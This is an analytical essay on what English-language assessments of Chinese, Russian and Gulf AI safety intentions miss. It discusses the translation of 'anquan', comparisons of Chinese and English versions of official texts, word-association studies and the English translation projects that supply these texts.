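# What English-language assessments of Chinese, Russian and Gulf AI safety intentions miss

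## How intentions are read from published texts, and where language matters

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through deliberate misuse, or through loss of control, when a system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. Several countries now build advanced AI, and each has reason to ask what the others intend to do about these dangers. Here, "AI safety intentions" means what a state, laboratory or community of experts intends to do about the risks of AI, as distinct from what it is able to do. A government may offer talks or share safety research if it thinks a rival takes the risks seriously, but probably will not if it thinks the rival is bluffing.

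Analysts writing in English often judge the AI safety intentions of China, Russia and the Arab Gulf states, but much of the evidence is in Chinese, Russian or Arabic. The coverage gap is the relevant original-language material that an English-language assessment leaves out or gets wrong.

### Who assesses, and from what

Foreign ministries and intelligence services publish little of their assessments of other states. Think tanks and universities do most of the public work. Some of the closest reading comes from Beijing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), for example, reviews a year of Chinese policy, research and company pledges for English-language readers. People at AI companies also contribute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American laboratory Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Alex Colville disputes this in China Media Project's *How China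 Sees AI Safety* (2025).

These assessments all rely on published texts because outsiders cannot attend the meetings where states make decisions. The Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership body, had held only two study sessions on AI by the spring of 2025. According to a translator's note from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, an invited expert lectures at these sessions and Xi Jinping, the party leader, gives a speech. Outsiders get a summary from the state news agency, Xinhua.

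The evidence can be narrow. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, bases its account of how Beijing weighs the risks of AI on four newly translated documents: a journal article by a professor and a master's student, a think-tank white paper, remarks by a vice minister, and a report of a cabinet meeting. Creemers concluded that managing risk comes first for Beijing, particularly where the regime's own integrity is at stake. Both analysts know far more of the literature, but a reader who does not know Chinese can check their judgments only against these four documents. The gloomiest, on American hegemony, is the article by the professor and the student.

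### From a text to an intention

A government that declares AI must always stay under human control may mean it. It may also be speaking mainly to foreigners whose trust or invitations it wants, or the statement may commit it to so little that any government would sign. All three readings fit China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on advanced AI from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points out that the declaration put no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had a separate motive for attending because they worried about being excluded from international rule-making. Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, left open whether this was "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering".

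Looking for costly signals helps to tell these apart. In a brief on signalling in AI, CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through. A sender can tie its own hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by setting up licensing and registration for algorithms. Instalment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems. Reducible costs are paid up front but can be recovered, as with investment in interpretable models.

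China's registration regime for chatbots counts as a sunk cost on that scheme. Before launch, a developer has to put its model through an assessment and give regulators access to it, and both provincial and national authorities have to approve. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. Governments do not usually run such a laborious process for show. But the assessors test largely for forbidden content, discrimination and commercial violations, so the process shows that Beijing is serious about AI risk as the regulators define it and leaves open whether that definition includes loss of control.

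The same test works on individuals. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a Logogram newsletter essay, describes two heads of state-backed laboratories who advocate safety work. Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory supports one of the largest clusters of safety research in China, while Huang Tiejun's Beijing Academy of AI has produced little such research.

A text's intended audience also affects what it shows about intentions. Some Chinese texts are published for foreign readers from the start. The English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, appeared the day the plan was launched at a Shanghai conference. Other texts address both domestic and foreign readers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies released a joint pledge in Chinese and English, and the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety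 Commitments* describes such commitments as "key to earning the trust of the global community". This states one motive fairly openly but does not rule out others.

Domestic-audience texts are written for readers inside the country and usually have no official English version. Their writers want local officials to act on them or the local public to accept them, and give little thought to foreign opinion. Logogram uses this point against the suspicion that Chinese scientists voice fears about AI to lull foreigners. Most of the speeches were in Chinese, to audiences in China, and nobody promoted them in English, so they would have been a poor way to deceive foreigners. The essay adds that domestic statements have their own distortions. Speakers generally avoid contradicting party guidelines, prominent people sometimes repeat a message on instruction, and some scientists may take up AI safety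 to present themselves as being among the world's far-sighted technologists.

Even an organization's name can differ in emphasis between languages. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a body that China launched as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety. A single name means little, but researchers have measured similar differences across whole documents.

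### Document authority

Document authority is how far a text binds or represents the state. Concordia AI sorts China's domestic AI governance into layers, from overarching national guidance through regulations and ethics rules to voluntary standards and local action. Adding the texts that come from outside government gives a rough order:

1. Party decisions. At the Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting that comes round about every five years, the party's Central Committee adopted a decision that sets the domestic agenda. Ministries will have to carry it out, but the wording leaves them plenty of room over how.
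2. Laws, which the national legislature passes. The National Security Law is the example that heads its field. China had no general AI law at the start of 2025, and Concordia AI thought even the timing of a first draft uncertain.
3. Regulations. Seven authorities, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, jointly issued interim rules on generative AI in 2023, according to China Daily's *Rise of AI presents dual challenges on security front* (2024).
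4. Standards. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the one that English readers know through CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The editors at CSET doubted how far anyone could enforce its stricter parts in so competitive an industry.
5. Think-tank reports. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, wrote a white paper on AI and anquan that appears in excerpts in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper”* (2019).
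6. Scholars' essays, such as the journal article on ChatGPT and national security by Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, the professor and student whom Arcesati and Creemers read.
7. Laboratory papers. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate.

The order does not rank documents by usefulness. A standard is formally voluntary, yet companies cannot ignore TC260's list of risks, because the assessment for registering a chatbot draws on it. Documents from the same issuer can also differ in weight. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, which Colville, in China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), called a roadmap or even a wishlist. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that TC260's ethics and safety guidelines of May 2026 are described as a "principle-based and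 reference technical document".

Low-ranking texts can also contain ideas that the leadership later adopts. In 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry wrote into a set of ethical norms that AI must always stay under human control. Sheehan treats that document as soft law from one ministry, which need not have reflected the leadership's views. Two years later Xi used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative. Analysts who had dismissed the 2021 norms as lacking authority would have missed the start of this position. The sequence is also modest evidence of sincerity, because China used the phrase at home before using it abroad.

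### Four ways to miss something

Between a text in Chinese, Russian or Arabic and a sound judgement in English, four things can go wrong.

Failure of access means that outside readers cannot reach a text or have no practical way to find it. TC260 posted its official interpretation of the 2026 guidelines on its account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. English readers can follow it because SESEC, a European standards project, translated it as *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). The translators disclaim responsibility for errors and defer to the Chinese text. Without such a translation, a post like this is effectively inaccessible to English readers.

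A selection failure occurs when a text is public but nobody picks it up, or nobody does so in time. China published its guidelines for building a system of AI standards on 2 July 2024. *Translation Snapshot* dates CSET's translation to 1 October 2025, fifteen months later.

Mistranslation is the most obvious of the four failures. Interpret: China, a translation project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, translated the Chinese Communist Party's study guide to the Third Plenum, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*. The translation calls Britain's AI Safety Summit the "AI Security Summit".

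A failure of weighing occurs when the reader has an accurate text but misjudges its authority or context. In March 2024, Zhang, Yang and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a full legal text with chapters and numbered articles. The rest of the title is "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars". Six university academics and an engineer from CAICT wrote it, and it came out on a university institute's WeChat account. Yet the translator introduces it as a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI law. AGORA, an English-language database, lists it as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, with the caution that it "has not been enacted or otherwise finalized". The caution is accurate, but it would also fit a government bill. Funding translation would not fix this failure, because the translation already exists.

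### One word or two

In English, safety mostly concerns accidents and other unintended harm, while security concerns adversaries, though the distinction is untidy. Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both. To English-speaking specialists, "AI safety" suggests extreme risks from very capable systems. The equivalent Chinese phrase may mean that, the protection of a model from hackers, or the suppression of politically sensitive answers, and there is a continuing dispute over which meaning applies in Chinese standards. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear from context.

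Other translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time anquan appears. In a note to the English version of the scholars' draft, the translator explains that they rendered the word case by case. Article 4 therefore has the state assuring the "safety" of AI, while Article 8 obliges developers and users to protect "AI security", and someone reading only the English would reasonably suppose that these were two subjects. DigiChina mostly chose "security" for the CAICT white paper, where anquan covers opaque algorithms, unemployment, and the use of AI to censor online content. The choice also affects what people find. A 2021 paper that Huang Tiejun co-wrote, on risks from AI as capable as humans, deals with systems that escape human control, but its English title uses "Security Risks", so a search for "AI safety" would miss that title.

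Russian has the same ambiguity. Bezopasnost (безопасность) appears both in the name of the Federal Security Service and in tekhnika bezopasnosti, the ordinary term for workplace safety rules. The same Russian phrase can therefore mean "AI safety" or "AI security", and only the surrounding text can show which is meant.

Arabic has separate words for security and safety: amn (أمن), as in the UN Security Council, and salama (سلامة), as in road safety. An Arabic writer has to pick one or use both, so if the translator preserves the choice, readers can see a distinction that is obscured in Chinese and Russian. Readers still need to check the Gulf documents to learn how strictly officials there keep the two apart when they write about AI.

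### The Third Plenum line

A clause in the July 2024 plenum decision, the CCP Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), shows how much the translation of anquan can affect meaning. The clause is 建立人工智能安全监管制度, or word by word: establish, artificial intelligence, anquan, supervision or regulation (jianguan), system. The official English version translates anquan as safety ("institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence"), while Interpret: China translates it as security ("establish an AI security regulatory system").

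Both translations are defensible, but they render *anquan* and *jianguan* differently. For *jianguan*, "oversight" can mean only watching, while "regulation" suggests rules that companies have to obey. The official translation also turns a noun phrase into a purpose. It makes AI the thing that officials must make safe, while the Chinese doesn't specify who needs protecting from what.

Readers who start from "safety" will see a party that regards AI as a hazard, and will expect testing, incident reporting and perhaps a Chinese safety institute that foreign ones could work with. "Security" suggests a party guarding the state through tighter control of models, data and content, with much less to discuss with foreigners. The official translators' use of "safety" was new, since Concordia AI notes that translations of some earlier documents had "security". The change may reflect new thinking in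 Beijing, or a better sense of what foreign readers like to hear.

The clause closes section 51, on public security governance, after disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and what the official English calls "biosafety and biosecurity" (a single term in Chinese, shengwu anquan). Generative AI comes up separately, in section 40, under the governance of cyberspace. Sheehan concludes from this placement that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not the content chatbots produce. Colville, writing two weeks later, presented the clause as serving the generative AI line, which brings it closer to content control. Sheehan has the better case here, because the two lines are eleven sections apart, in different parts of the decision.

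The case for translating anquan as "safety" is not conclusive, however. Section 51 belongs to the part of the decision on national security, and the study guide describes AI anquan as a component of Xi's Overall National Security Outlook, a doctrine that extends national security to many fields. The guide's English version has "AI safety" in the heading of the relevant question and "AI security" in the next line, for the same two characters. The guide lists risks to employment, privacy, social ethics and the norms of international relations, and warns against growth at the expense of safety, but does not mention loss of control. A later opinion piece in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, came closer to the foreign sense of the term. By Sheehan's account, it called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

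Later wording from the leadership has leaned towards the hazard reading. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI referred to "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response systems", which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* ranks among the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document to that date. The Central Committee had used much the same vocabulary in section 51, which applies emergency response to disasters and other major public emergencies, and monitoring and early warning to biosafety and biosecurity.

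## Studies that compare texts side by side

The Third Plenum clause is one case, and almost any long translation contains some questionable wording. Measuring how much English readers miss requires applying a fixed method to many documents. Sabine Mokry did this for China's foreign policy statements as a doctoral candidate at Leiden University. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI documents, so the best measurements come from foreign policy. Other researchers have compared Chinese AI documents with American and European ones, but those comparisons don't measure what English readers miss.

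### Ninety-one foreign policy statements

*What is Lost in Translation* (Mokry, 2022) compares 91 speeches and policy documents that the Chinese government issued between 2013 and 2019 with the government's own English translations. The comparison covers selected passages about the government's view of the world, its foreign policy goals and the means it proposes to use. Mokry sorts the differences into three classes. A minor difference leaves the meaning unchanged, as when "international situation" in the Chinese becomes "world" in the English. A difference in degree conveys essentially the same meaning more strongly or more weakly. A substantive difference changes the meaning significantly.

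More than half of the statements contained some difference, and almost half contained at least one in degree or substance. The most authoritative texts, the reports to Party Congresses, all contained differences, with an average of three in degree. Xi Jinping's domestic speeches had no differences in degree, and most policy papers had no differences of any class. An analyst who sensibly starts with the documents that bind the party most, and reads them in English, is therefore relying on some of the least exact translations.

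Mokry reports in *What’s Lost in Translation*, a commentary on the study, that 91 percent of the substantive differences and 68 percent of the differences in degree alter the intentions China signals. In 70 percent of the substantive differences, the Chinese version signals more ambitions at odds with existing international norms and rules than the English does. In the Chinese text of the report to the 19th Party Congress, for instance, the government intends to accelerate the transformation of the global governance system, while in the official English it has encouraged that system's evolution. The English version of Xi's speech to the 2016 G20 summit left out a detailed description of problems in the international environment.

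Some of these differences may come from translators shortening the text. If they cut detail of every kind, the Chinese versions will contain more ambition because they contain more of everything. Mokry found that the Chinese versions are generally more detailed, including about concrete areas for international cooperation, so readers of the English can miss offers as well as ambitions. Shortening is a less likely explanation for the changed verbs, since replacing "accelerate" with "encourage" saves no space.

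The commentary gives percentages without totals. The smallest number of substantive differences that fits all its figures is 76, fewer than one per document. That is enough to support a general pattern, but it is weak evidence for the year-by-year trends it describes, such as a sharp rise in substantive differences in 2019.

### One sentence, word by word

Mokry's example of a substantive difference comes from *China and the World*, a 2019 policy paper that her commentary calls "China in the World". She translates the Chinese sentence 联合国在当代全球治理体系中处于核心地位 as "The United Nations is at the core of the current global governance system." The official English omits "current" (当代, literally "present-day") but otherwise matches her translation.

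"Current" ties the claim to today's arrangements and leaves room for others later. Without it, the sentence is closer to a standing commitment to the UN. But an English editor might have cut the word as redundant, because "is" already puts the sentence in the present. This sentence alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The rest of the corpus gives some support to Mokry's reading, because the Chinese versions repeatedly contain calls to change the system that are weaker in the English versions.

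Her example of a difference in degree is less convincing. The report to the 19th Party Congress contains the phrase 推动构建人类命运共同体, which she translates as "push forward the establishment of a community of shared future for mankind". The official translation is "build a community with a shared future for mankind". It omits "push forward" (推动), but a government that builds something arguably does more than one that pushes forward its establishment. Both versions also use "shared future" for 命运 (mingyun), which ordinarily means fate or destiny. Her own translation therefore adopts some of the official wording she is checking, though elsewhere in the commentary she writes "shared destiny".

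### The machine-translation check

Mokry then tested whether someone who can't read Chinese could have found the differences. She ran the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL and compared the results with the official English. Both tools revealed every difference in degree. Google Translate recovered 94.7 percent of the substantive differences and DeepL 97.4 percent. The one difference that both tools missed is in the 2019 paper, where the English describes China as "a country that suffered abuse and humiliation in the past" but the Chinese has 大国 (daguo), a great power. The two characters literally mean "big country", which may be why the tools missed it.

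This is good news for analysts who cannot read Chinese, and today's language models help them further. However, Mokry already knew where the differences were. Her check shows that a machine translation would have displayed them, but not how many harmless discrepancies a reader would have to sort through first, or whether that reader would notice that "current" mattered.

Her design has other limits. One researcher selected the passages, and a different selection might have produced different shares. Mokry has published a dataset of the statements and the differences, so others can test this. There is no baseline for how much official translations drift from their originals, in China or elsewhere. The corpus ends in 2019 and covers foreign policy, where the government has an obvious reason to sound milder abroad. Translators of a technical standard on chatbots may have less reason to soften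 it. The method requires an official translation, so it cannot measure what English readers miss in domestic-audience texts that have none.

### Which version to believe

Mokry leaves the motives behind the differences to further research. She cites Wang Naosheng, a translator at China's foreign ministry, who wrote that fidelity is the basic requirement and that translators weigh every word repeatedly. If he is right, words missing from a translation were probably left out deliberately.

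In *'Translators and traitors'*, Bell (2022), a researcher at the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, says the ministry's translations vary in quality. Professional translators in China often describe them with an idiom about building a cart behind closed doors, without checking that its wheels fit the road. Many are edited paraphrases of what an official said. Bell accepts that some differences may be intentional, but carelessness and a different readership explain others.

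A July 2022 meeting between the foreign ministers of Australia and China, Penny Wong and Wang Yi, shows how much differences between language versions can matter. Australian media reported that Beijing had issued four "demands" for repairing relations, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, replied that Australia "doesn't respond to demands". Several commentators blamed the media for distorting a friendly statement. Kevin Yam, a lawyer formerly based in Hong Kong, disagreed after reading the Chinese ministry's accounts of the meeting in both languages. He wrote that nothing in the English suggested demands, but "the Chinese version was different". Bell thinks Yam was not entirely wrong.

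Bell advises that the English version may sometimes be the better guide to what China actually told the other government. The Chinese text is aimed more at the public at home, so it may make an official sound tougher than he was in the room. Pearls and Irritations' *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation* describes a similar case from January 2025. In the Chinese account of a call with the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, Wang used a proverb that amounts to a warning to behave or face the consequences. In the official English version, Wang only expressed the hope that Rubio would "act accordingly", and Rubio said there had been no warning.

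Bell also lists signs that a translation needs checking. A vivid physical image that seems out of place is often an idiom translated literally, such as "heads bashed bloody against a Great Wall of steel". Unusual precision can come from a translator who dislikes vagueness and has removed it. Beijing may understand a loose phrase about what each side expects, especially in a joint statement, as a concrete obligation whose scope it can later redefine. This last warning applies to joint statements about AI, which are usually loosely worded.

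### A report published on the morning of a summit

On 13 May 2026, as President Trump arrived in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations published a report in Chinese and English on coexistence between China and the United States. The institute is a research arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Garcia (2026), who teaches at the US Army War College, compares the two versions in *Lost in Translation* and concludes that American officials should not take Beijing's wish for stability as a sign that the two countries' aims are converging.

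The argument depends on the report's central term, "strategic stalemate". Mao Zedong used it in 1938 for the second of three phases in a long war between a weak side and a strong one. The weak side first defends itself, then gathers strength while neither side can win outright, and finally attacks. Garcia reads the report as placing China in the second phase and leaving the third unnamed. On this reading, China extracts cooperation through struggle, and the cooperation lasts as long as the balance of forces makes it useful.

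Garcia grants that the main claim, a move "from initial stalemate to comprehensive stalemate", is plain in both the Chinese and the English, but he says the English obscures three other formulations. The first is "seeking cooperation through struggle, seeking stability through struggle", which the English renders as "struggle as a tool for cooperation and stability". The English is clumsier, but its readers still learn that struggle is the means and cooperation the end, and in Mokry's scheme the difference would hardly count as substantive. In the second, the English says China "dared to fight and was skilled in fighting", which conveys the words but loses the echo of Mao. The third is "historical initiative". Garcia explains its place in Xi's thinking but doesn't quote the English for comparison.

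So the conclusion depends mostly on interpretation. A reader who knew Mao's lectures could reach it from the English version, and the Chinese text would not persuade a reader who rejected the Maoist reading. Machine translation would not help either, because it recovers missing words, not a missing allusion.

The interpretation is plausible but weaker than Garcia presents it. He asserts that the term has "a single unambiguous referent" for Chinese policy readers, but cites no other recent uses to support this. The alarming third phase is his inference. He notes that official statements since the summit have not used the term, and argues that this does not count against him because the foreign ministry speaks for public diplomacy. He may well be right, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against him. The institute also published in English on the day of a summit, so foreigners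 were presumably among its intended readers. CSIS's *Translation Matters* describes a precedent for caution, in which one rendering of a Chinese phrase had a critical effect on the conclusions of a State Department paper in 2020.

The summit's practical results included a proposed protocol on AI. Garcia thinks China's preference for stability is probably genuine and that Washington should take up such offers in good faith. Even on his reading, an offer to talk about AI risks is real, but it is doubtful how long it will stand.

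### Chinese and American documents coded in the original

Other studies compare Chinese and foreign documents on the same subject to see how far they agree. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones. Researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original. The team found government documents through the regulation database Digital Policy Alert and a 2023 report by Concordia AI, and added white papers and model release papers from companies. It left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people.

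The coders went through each document line by line and labelled passages using a taxonomy of AI risks and ways to govern them, taken from the English-language database AGORA. The team added "dangerous capabilities" as a risk, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. This produced 430 labelled quotations, 241 of them Chinese. Two authors then separately graded how much the countries overlapped on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion.

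| Overlap | Meaning of the grade | Risks | Ways to govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Most or all of the material agrees | Limited transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Some agreement, with key differences | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing or registration |
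| Weak | Most of the evidence points to differing views | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The result on dangerous capabilities matters most for judging AI safety intentions. American laboratories state plainly that they need to test for such capabilities. The team found that the Chinese documents showed awareness of the American practice and the beginnings of a Chinese one. CAICT's safety benchmark for AI models included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 test items, but filed them under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. Under the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, the question was how much a model adds to what a would-be weapon maker could already do with the internet. Judging by the category, the Chinese test is closer to checking whether the model says something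 forbidden, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

The Chinese position was also changing. TC260's 2024 safety standard for generative AI mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. CAICT renamed its category to refer to bottom lines or red lines. The team found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or escape human control, but much more American discussion of them.

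The study shows that reading documents in the original language is feasible at this scale, but it reveals less about the coverage gap than it might seem to. Its references credit English translators for the TC260 standard, the CAICT benchmark results and the rules on recommendation algorithms, so an English reader could have reached much of the finding on dangerous capabilities. The original language probably mattered more for the company white papers. Corporate documents supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations. The study drew its government documents from two English-language sources, so it would have missed any regulation that neither included, however well the coders read Chinese.

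The team did not calculate inter-coder reliability, which measures how often separate coders give the same text the same label. Instead, it reviewed doubtful cases and had an editor check samples. The line between "moderate" and "strong" is therefore a judgement by people who openly say they were looking for common ground. The corpus dates from April 2024, before the Third Plenum decision and TC260's governance framework. The American portion is more outdated because it relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which the next administration rescinded.

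### The words around anquan

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. They measured which words occur near "safety", or near *anquan* in Chinese, in official texts on AI that China, the United States and the European Union issued between 2023 and 2025. They argue that the three use the same vocabulary for different objects, which they call structural incommensurability. If they are right, agreement between China and the West on "AI safety" is largely agreement on the term rather than on what it refers to.

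Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. The software slides a window of 15 words along the text and records which words fall inside it together. For two words x and y, with P standing for the share of windows that contain them,

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y).

A score of 0 means two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they appear only together. In the European texts, the word most strongly associated with "safety" is "health", at 0.517. In the American texts it is "robustness", at 0.383, followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the word most strongly associated with anquan is wending (稳定), "stability", at 0.242, followed by words for testing, for rights and interests, and for threat. Guo and Zhang conclude that anquan in practice means maintaining social order.

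The published counts are weak evidence that Americans treat safety as an engineering property. In the American corpus, "safety" appears in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15, and the two together in 14. The published scores imply about 2,010 windows in all, so chance would predict about two shared windows. Fourteen is 6.7 times the expected number, which the formula converts to a score of 0.383. But each window is 15 words long and advances one word at a time, so a single use of a word is counted in 15 windows. "Robustness" therefore appears to have occurred only once in the whole American corpus as processed. The same appears true of "reliability", and these two words supply the claim's two strongest links.

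The evidence on the Chinese side is firmer. Anquan occurs 196 times, and "stability" appears in 135 windows, which works out to about nine mentions, nearly all of them close to anquan. But wending, the word translated as "stability", can describe a service that does not crash as easily as a society without unrest. The 2023 interim rules on generative AI, for example, require providers to offer "safe, stable and continuous" service. Guo and Zhang publish no list of documents, so nobody can check which sense is more common.

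The comparison is also uneven, because anquan covers both safety and security, but in the English texts Guo and Zhang look only at the words that appear near "safety" and treat "security" as a separate word. A fairer test would pool the two English words. Working from translations would make the comparison worse, because a count would partly reflect the translator's habits. CSET's translation of guidelines on large AI models in government offices, for example, uses both words for anquan.

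The two studies disagree partly because of their methods. Siddiqui and colleagues sorted Chinese texts into categories from an American taxonomy, and none of their eight risks is a threat to political stability. A Chinese concern that has no category cannot lower the measured overlap. Guo and Zhang set out to test whether stability is central to anquan, using a method that counts words without analyzing sentences. They found that words for filing, grading and testing also cluster around anquan, which fits the registration regime for chatbots. This finding supports the modest claim that Chinese officials use the word for a particular set of procedures, but it does not show that those procedures exclude the risks that worry foreigners.

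### An AI document in two languages

None of this work sets a Chinese AI document beside its own English version. Mokry has since turned to AI, and *Competing ambitions regarding the global governance of artificial intelligence* (Mokry and Gurol, 2024) compares how China, the United States and the European Union each frame the regulation of AI worldwide. It finds that regulation has become an instrument of their rivalry. CAA Papers (2026), a policy brief on China's AI narratives at the United Nations, draws on 794 speeches by Chinese diplomats, all in Chinese.

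The closest thing to a side-by-side comparison concerns the pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The Chinese title uses one word, anquan, where the English text refers to "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment cited the pledge as evidence of "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on catastrophic risks. China Media Project objects that ten of the signatories had contributed to a Chinese standard that puts political content at the top of its list of AI risks, and that the pledge probably uses anquan in that sense. The overlap in membership is a good reason for doubt. But companies can promise to test for both political content and catastrophic risks, and only a clause-by-clause comparison of the full texts would show whether these companies did.

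Material for a larger study exists. The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework came out in a bilingual edition, according to SESEC. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has an English title supplied by its Chinese drafters, which differs slightly from the one CSET chose.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao 2026), a bilingual paper by a single author, shows what such a comparison would turn up. It addresses Chinese engineers first and adds an English version for international readers. It opens with the British government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the Chinese text, the government stressed that the new body would bring national security, criminal misuse and related protective work into its core mission (纳入其核心使命). The English text calls these subjects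 "central to its mission". The Chinese leaves room for other things in the core mission, while the English puts these subjects at its centre. In Mokry's scheme this would be a difference in degree, with the English as the stronger version. Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, had no diplomatic reason to shade the meaning. Some differences in any official translation must be similarly innocent, so a baseline would be very useful.

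A few lines later Zhao calls the paper's proposal 逆耳 (ni'er), "grating on the ear". The word recalls a Chinese saying that honest advice grates on the ear, so a Chinese reader also understands Zhao to be claiming that the advice is honest. The English version uses "uncomfortable", which loses that claim. Garcia describes the same kind of loss, though here it has no consequences.

Most tellingly, Zhao leaves both names of the British institute in English, even in the Chinese version. Both would normally become 人工智能安全研究所 in Chinese, which would make the old and new names identical.

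Zhao argues that the ambiguity of *anquan* harms Chinese engineers. Suppose a company claims that its self-driving system is safe because it has a remedy for every hazard it has identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on a software update could change how the car perceives the road, and the claim would no longer hold. Zhao writes that if the paperwork uses *anquan* for both problems, reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for evidence about attackers.

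Zhao proposes keeping anquan for safety and using 安保 (anbao), which already refers to the protection of people and buildings, for security. If Chinese researchers adopted this, foreign readers could tell from the Chinese text which one an author meant. But Zhao would leave the official names of laws and standards as they are, so the ambiguity would last longest in the documents that best represent the state.

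## Translation projects and what they leave out

A few projects translate or summarize domestic-audience texts that have no official English version. Most are small, and each chooses documents for its own reasons.

### The American service that closed

For four decades the US government was the largest public supplier of translations. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), an arm of the CIA, monitored foreign broadcasts and newspapers for the intelligence agencies. From 1974 the public could also read a broad selection of its translations, updated daily. In the 1990s these moved to a subscription database, World News Connection. Its archive holds 856,013 items from 1995 to 2013, according to the Center for Research Libraries' *World News Connection* (2024), which works out to more than 120 a day.

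Public access to the CIA's translated news reports ended on 31 December 2013, though officials kept their access. *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the agency's explanation that the feed had become outdated, updating it would cost too much, and machine translation was "now readily available to individuals on the Internet". In 1992 the service's deputy director, J. Niles Riddel, had defended public access, arguing that outside scholars used the material in work that government analysts valued.

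The US Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) chose its sources to suit intelligence needs, and copyright limited what it could release. But it translated widely enough that researchers could search its archive for things nobody had thought important at the time. Later translation projects mostly choose documents one at a time. The public archive ends before China's national AI plan of 2017 and Russia's AI strategy of 2019, so it misses nearly everything that matters for judging AI safety intentions.

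### CSET

In technology, CSET comes closest to a replacement. An outside firm, Etcetera Language Group, does much of the translating, and Ben Murphy edits. Before joining CSET, Murphy spent 14 years at the CIA, partly as a linguist and translation manager, according to CSET's page *Ben Murphy*.

CSET numbers its translations in sequence. One translated in November 2023 is number 574, and one from May 2026 is number 672. If the sequence has no large gaps, CSET translates about forty documents a year on all subjects. Readers can request documents through a form, but the staff decide what to translate. In mid-2026, CSET's *Reports* page showed seven recent Chinese documents, two of which concerned AI safety. The seven included plans for the electronics industry and for AI in schools, and a list of 67 technologies that Beijing wants to commercialize.

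CSET's donors have interests in the subject. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as giving at least $1 million each. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Leidos, a defence contractor, gave less than $100,000, and the chipmaker Nvidia less than $15,000. CSET says it takes money only from donors who respect its independence, and nothing suggests that a donor has ever chosen a document for translation.

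The intended readers probably matter more. CSET's staff describe themselves as "trusted advisors to the national security community", and the 2025 projects featured in the annual report include a study of nearly 3,000 Chinese military AI contracts. A centre with those readers will naturally translate industrial plans and examine safety rules for signs of party control.

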